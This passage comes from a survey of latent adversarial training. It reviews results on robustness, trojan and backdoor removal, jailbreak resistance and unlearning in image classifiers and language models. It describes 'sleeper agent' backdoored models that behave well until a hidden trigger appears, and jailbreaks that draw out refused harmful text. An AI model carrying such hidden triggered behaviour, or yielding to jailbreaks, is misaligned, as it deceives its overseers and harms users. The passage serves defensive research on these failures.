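and let g compute the score a − 3b and answer "bright" if it is positive. This classifier is right about every image. For x = 0.9, the activations are (0.4, 0) and the score is 0.4. Adding 0.2 to b makes the activations (0.4, 0.2) and the score −0.2, so the answer changes to "dark". However, no image produces these activations, because a pixel cannot be both brighter and darker than 0.5. LAT would still treat this as an error and adjust the weights, for example by reducing the 3 to less than 2. So it puts pressure on the network during training but does not find an image that the network gets wrong.

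In a real network, an early layer might turn the 784 pixels of an MNIST digit into 25,088 activations (32 for each pixel). The activations that images can produce fill at most a 784-dimensional part of that space, so nearly every perturbation leads to activations that no image produces. A later layer may have fewer activations than the image has pixels. Perturbed activations there may match some image, but that image may look like static.

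Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, see this mismatch as an advantage. An unusual input can affect the output only through the hidden activations. If g gives the right answer everywhere within the budget around h(x), it also gives the right answer for any input whose activations fall there, including inputs that nobody thought to test.

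Steering is a related way of changing a language model's behaviour, by adding a fixed list of numbers to its activations. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) proves that, under practical assumptions about the model's weights, almost surely no prompt of limited length produces the same activations as steering. Prompts are sequences of tokens from a finite vocabulary, so those of limited length can produce only finitely many activation states in a continuous space. Searches on three language models also found no matching prompt. The theorem rules out only exact matches, so a prompt with different activations could still lead to the same reply. It also doesn't cover LAT, whose perturbations differ from input to input, but the counting argument gives no reason to expect those to match a prompt either.

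### Fragile layers in robust classifiers

Early work on LAT aimed to improve robustness to pixel attacks. In *Harnessing the Vulnerability of Latent Layers in Adversarially Trained Models*, Kumari, Singh and colleagues (2019) ran PGD on the hidden layers of classifiers that had already been adversarially trained on pixels. They based each layer's budget on the largest change that a pixel attack caused in any of that layer's activations, averaged over the test images. Accuracy was mostly lower under these attacks than under pixel attacks. It tended to fall as the attacked layer got deeper, then recover somewhat in the last layers.

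The budget may explain part of this fragility. A pixel attack might move one activation by the full amount and most of the others by much less, while an attack on the hidden activations can move all of them by the full amount at once.

Kumari and colleagues justify strengthening the hidden layers with Lipschitz constants. A function's Lipschitz constant L is the largest factor by which it can magnify a change in its input. For two functions in sequence,

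L_f ≤ L_g · L_h

so reducing L_g reduces the upper limit on L_f. It need not reduce L_f itself, because g may be most sensitive to changes that h never produces, as in the one-pixel example.

They used LAT to fine-tune the robust classifiers for one to five passes through the training data. Each step works as follows:

1. Run PGD on the pixels of a batch of images, as in ordinary adversarial training.
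2. Compute h(x) for the clean images and run PGD on these activations.
3. Add the two losses, with a weight of 0.2 on the pixel loss and 0.8 on the hidden one, and update the network's weights once.

The table compares this with the same amount of further pixel-space adversarial training. The attacks could change each pixel by up to 0.3 on MNIST and 8/255 on the other datasets. Restricted ImageNet groups some ImageNet classes into nine.

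| Dataset | PGD accuracy, pixel training | PGD accuracy, LAT | Clean accuracy, pixel training | Clean accuracy, LAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 47.1% | 53.8% | 87.3% | 87.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 22.7% | 27.0% | 60.4% | 60.9% |
| SVHN | 54.6% | 60.2% | 91.9% | 91.7% |
| Restricted ImageNet | 17.5% | 22.0% | 91.8% | 89.9% |
| MNIST | 93.8% | 94.2% | 98.4% | 98.4% |

LAT improved accuracy under PGD by 4 to 7 points on every dataset except MNIST, which had little room for improvement. (The paper's text gives 8 points for SVHN, but its table gives 5.7.) Clean accuracy fell noticeably only on Restricted ImageNet. The gain came from the search, since random noise in the hidden layer changed PGD accuracy by at most 1.3 points.

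These figures are for the best layer in each network, which could slightly overstate LAT's benefit. But on CIFAR-10, picking one of four layers at random at each step still gave 53.5%. A network can also score well under PGD merely because its gradients point the attack in the wrong direction. Kumari and colleagues checked for this with black-box attacks on CIFAR-10, and the LAT network was more robust to those too.

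### Carrying a hidden fault back to an image

Kumari and colleagues also tried to turn hidden errors into adversarial images. Their latent attack first finds a change Δ to the hidden activations that causes an error. It then looks for a pixel change μ, within the usual limit, that comes closest to reproducing the changed activations:

minimise |h(x + μ) − (h(x) + Δ)| over μ

The attack alternates between the two searches, starting each round from the latest image.

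On CIFAR-10 the attack reduced accuracy to 47.46%, compared with 47.41% for PGD. On CIFAR-100 the figures were 22.87% and 23.01%, and on MNIST 90.78% and 92.52%. The attack was about as strong as PGD, even though the hidden layers had looked much more fragile than the whole network. This is probably because small pixel changes cannot reproduce most of the hidden-layer errors.

### Faster training

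The inner search makes adversarial training slow. A single FGSM step is much faster, but networks trained this way can suddenly lose all their robustness to PGD, a failure called catastrophic overfitting. Park and Lee (2021), in *Reliably fast adversarial training via latent adversarial perturbation*, prevented this by adding single-step perturbations to two hidden layers as well as to the image. Backpropagation already passes through every hidden layer to compute the pixel gradient, so getting the hidden-layer gradients takes no extra backpropagation.

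At each chosen layer k, with gradient gₖ, the method adds η · sign(gₖ). To first order, this raises the loss by η times the sum of the absolute values in gₖ, so training on the perturbed network approximately minimises

ℒ + Σₖ η‖gₖ‖₁

The second term penalises large gradients in the hidden layers. Park and Lee argue that this keeps the loss closer to linear, which matters because FGSM relies on a linear approximation.

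They compared training methods on CIFAR-10 with the same network:

| Training method | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 87.4% | 0.0% | 101 minutes |
| Park and Lee | 85.9% | 44.6% | 105 minutes |
| FGSM with gradient alignment | 82.9% | 46.2% | 298 minutes |
| Seven-step PGD | 84.9% | 48.7% | 383 minutes |

Gradient alignment is another method for keeping the loss close to linear. Park and Lee's method was nearly as fast as FGSM and avoided the collapse, but was 4 points less robust than PGD training. On Tiny ImageNet, a harder dataset, it reached 16.4% in 13 hours, while PGD training reached 18.8% in 52 hours.

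The choice of layers was critical. When Park and Lee perturbed two later layers instead of the two early ones, robustness fell to zero. But Kumari and colleagues got their best CIFAR-10 results by perturbing a fairly deep layer, so the right depth seems to depend on the network and the training method.

### Training for failures that nobody has found

In 2024, Casper and colleagues used LAT for a different purpose, to prepare a classifier for failures that its developers did not foresee. They perturb its activations during training, although they do not expect anyone to tamper with them later. Casper also led the work on feature-level adversaries, but that method changes the inner layers of a generator, so it still produces an image.

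They first planted trojans, or backdoors, in the networks, each trojan with its own trigger. They then fine-tuned each network on clean data, which contained none of the triggers, using one of three methods: input-space adversarial training, LAT, or random hidden perturbations of the same size as LAT's. Finally, they measured clean performance, robustness to attacks not used in training, and how much of the trojans remained.

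Each method can trade clean accuracy for robustness, so a single pair of scores would not be a fair comparison. Casper and colleagues plotted many training runs and compared the Pareto frontiers, which are the sets of results that no other result beats on both measures.

The ImageNet tests used a ResNet-50 network with eight planted trojans. Four had a square patch as the trigger, and four had an ordinary feature that already appeared in some photographs. The tests also included 18 kinds of attack that none of the methods had trained on. Every point on the frontiers came from LAT. LAT's improvement in the area under the frontier was 68% greater than input-space training's for unseen attacks and for patch trojans, but only 1.5% greater for natural-feature trojans. These percentages compare areas on a graph, not accuracy. Input-space training made most networks less robust to the unseen attacks.

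The results for text were weaker. In the classification task, a language model called DeBERTa had to detect descriptions of people getting injured. In two generation tests, based on different datasets, a chat model called Llama-2-7B had to unlearn undesirable text and eight planted nonsense sentences.

| Task | Unseen attacks or undesirable text | Planted trojans |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet classification | LAT clearly better | LAT clearly better for patches, about equal for natural features |
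| Injury classification | LAT better by 1.1% in area | LAT better by 1.0% in area |
| Text generation, Anthropic-HH data | No clear difference | LAT better |
| Text generation, BeaverTails data | LAT better | Input-space training better |

In some of the text-generation runs, all three methods made a trojan more entrenched. Training on clean data under perturbation is therefore not a safe way to remove an unknown trojan unless the result can be checked.

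The text comparisons are also, in effect, between an early layer and a slightly later one, rather than strictly between the input and a hidden layer. Words are discrete, so a gradient can't change one slightly, and the "input-space" method instead perturbed the word embeddings, the numbers that the first layer produces for each token. The differences may have been small because the two layers are close together.

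LAT also had an advantage in tuning, because the researchers tried several layers and kept the one with high clean and robust performance, a choice that input-space training doesn't offer. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that LAT is less predictable, needs more configuration and is sensitive to the choice of layer. The size of a hidden perturbation is also hard to interpret because hidden activations have no common scale, whereas a pixel change of 8/255 means the same thing in any photograph.

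### Targeted training of language models

The LAT methods above are untargeted, since the perturbation may cause any error. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, a follow-up that shares some authors with the previous paper, used a targeted version. For a prompt x with a good reply y and a bad reply ỹ, the two sides have different objectives:

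- perturbation: minimise ℒ(g(h(x) + δ), ỹ) over δ
- model: minimise ℒ(g(h(x) + δ), y) over the weights

The perturbation pushes the model towards the bad reply, and the model learns to give the good one anyway. Perturbing four evenly spaced layers usually worked better than perturbing one.

They applied this to three problems. One was jailbreaks, inputs that get a model to produce harmful text its developers trained it to refuse. On Llama-3-8B, the success rate across six kinds of test averaged 19.6% for the original model, 6.0% after further training to refuse, and 1.8% when they added perturbations. The perturbed version included embedding perturbations as well as LAT, so LAT may not account for all of the final improvement. The automatic grader also sometimes counted failed attacks as successes, so the true rates may be lower. General ability fell slightly, with accuracy on MMLU, a broad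 test of knowledge, at 61.3% instead of 63.9%.

On Llama-2-7B, the method matched or outperformed R2D2, which searches for adversarial text, on all but one measure. R2D2 used about 36 times as many GPU hours.

The second problem was removing backdoors when the trigger is unknown. Standard preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse replies, had little effect on most of five backdoored models, while adding LAT worked on all five. In one model, the average safety rating of replies to prompts with the trigger was −6.95 before training, −1.27 after preference training and 2.78 with LAT. Sheshadri and colleagues suggest that LAT solves the "sleeper agent" problem, in which a model behaves well until a hidden trigger appears. That seems too strong, because their training data included harmful replies broadly like those the backdoor produced, and a developer facing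 an unknown backdoor may not know what behaviour to look for.

The third problem was unlearning, or removing unwanted knowledge from a model. LAT improved the removal, but models could still relearn the knowledge easily. After brief retraining on a little of the removed material, models that had unlearned with LAT recovered 59.9% of the lost performance on average, compared with 74.7% for models that had unlearned without it.

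Sheshadri and colleagues also found LAT hard to tune. The dataset, the layers and the size of the perturbation all affected the results, and combining LAT with R2D2 made training unstable. All the models had fewer than 10 billion parameters, so the experiments provide little evidence about the much larger systems now in use.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

More recent work has found a weakness in the untargeted method. Abbas, Petrova and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal*, examined how Llama-2-7B represents the difference between harmful and harmless requests. With LAT, two directions in the hidden activations accounted for about 74% of the variation, compared with 49% to 54% for the other two models they tested. They had expected LAT to spread this information over many directions.

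This concentration seems to make the model easier to tamper with for someone with access to its weights. In a test of one kind of tampering, the model with LAT still refused 16.9% of 520 harmful requests, compared with 20.4% for the original model and 38.1% for a model trained with embedding perturbations. The gap between LAT and the original is within the margin of error, but the gap between LAT and embedding perturbations is not. LAT did help against tampering based on the other models' activations. The study covered only one small model, and LAT was not designed for this threat, but the result suggests that training on hidden perturbations may not protect against every change to the hidden activations.

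Another difficulty with LAT is the computation it requires. In *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates*, He, Lin and colleagues (2026) estimate that an eight-step inner search takes about two-thirds of LAT's computation. To reduce this, they compute the perturbations on a copy of the model with a quarter of the neurons in its MLP blocks removed, then apply them to the full model. The pruned copy plays the same role as the surrogate in a transfer attack. They also keep the original weights fixed and train only a correction to the hidden activations, which amounts to 0.0118% of the parameters. Together, the two changes cut the computation per step by 29.6% on average, with a moderate loss of robustness.

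The location of the correction mattered here too. Correcting only the last token's activations in the last layer gave little protection, because attention carries over disturbances from earlier tokens. Correcting a run of tokens in an early or middle layer worked much better.

Other researchers have adapted the method to new goals. *Same Question, Different Words* (2025) uses hidden perturbations to train language models to give consistent answers to reworded versions of the same prompt. *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits* (2026) applies targeted LAT to statements about personality. Training teaches the model to disagree with an undesirable statement while the perturbation pushes it to agree.

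### Why it matters that there is no image

Searching a generator's latent space produces an image. A researcher can show it to people, discard it if a 3 has become an 8, try it on other classifiers and keep it as a test for later versions of the classifier. A hidden perturbation is a list of numbers that applies only to one layer of one network, and further training may change its effect.

LAT assumes that the original label y is still correct for h(x) + δ, which may be false if the budget is too large. On-manifold adversarial training can have the same problem, but a person can spot the wrong labels by looking at the decoded images. LAT produces no images to check, so the only sign may be lower accuracy on clean images, which could have other causes, such as a poor choice of layer.
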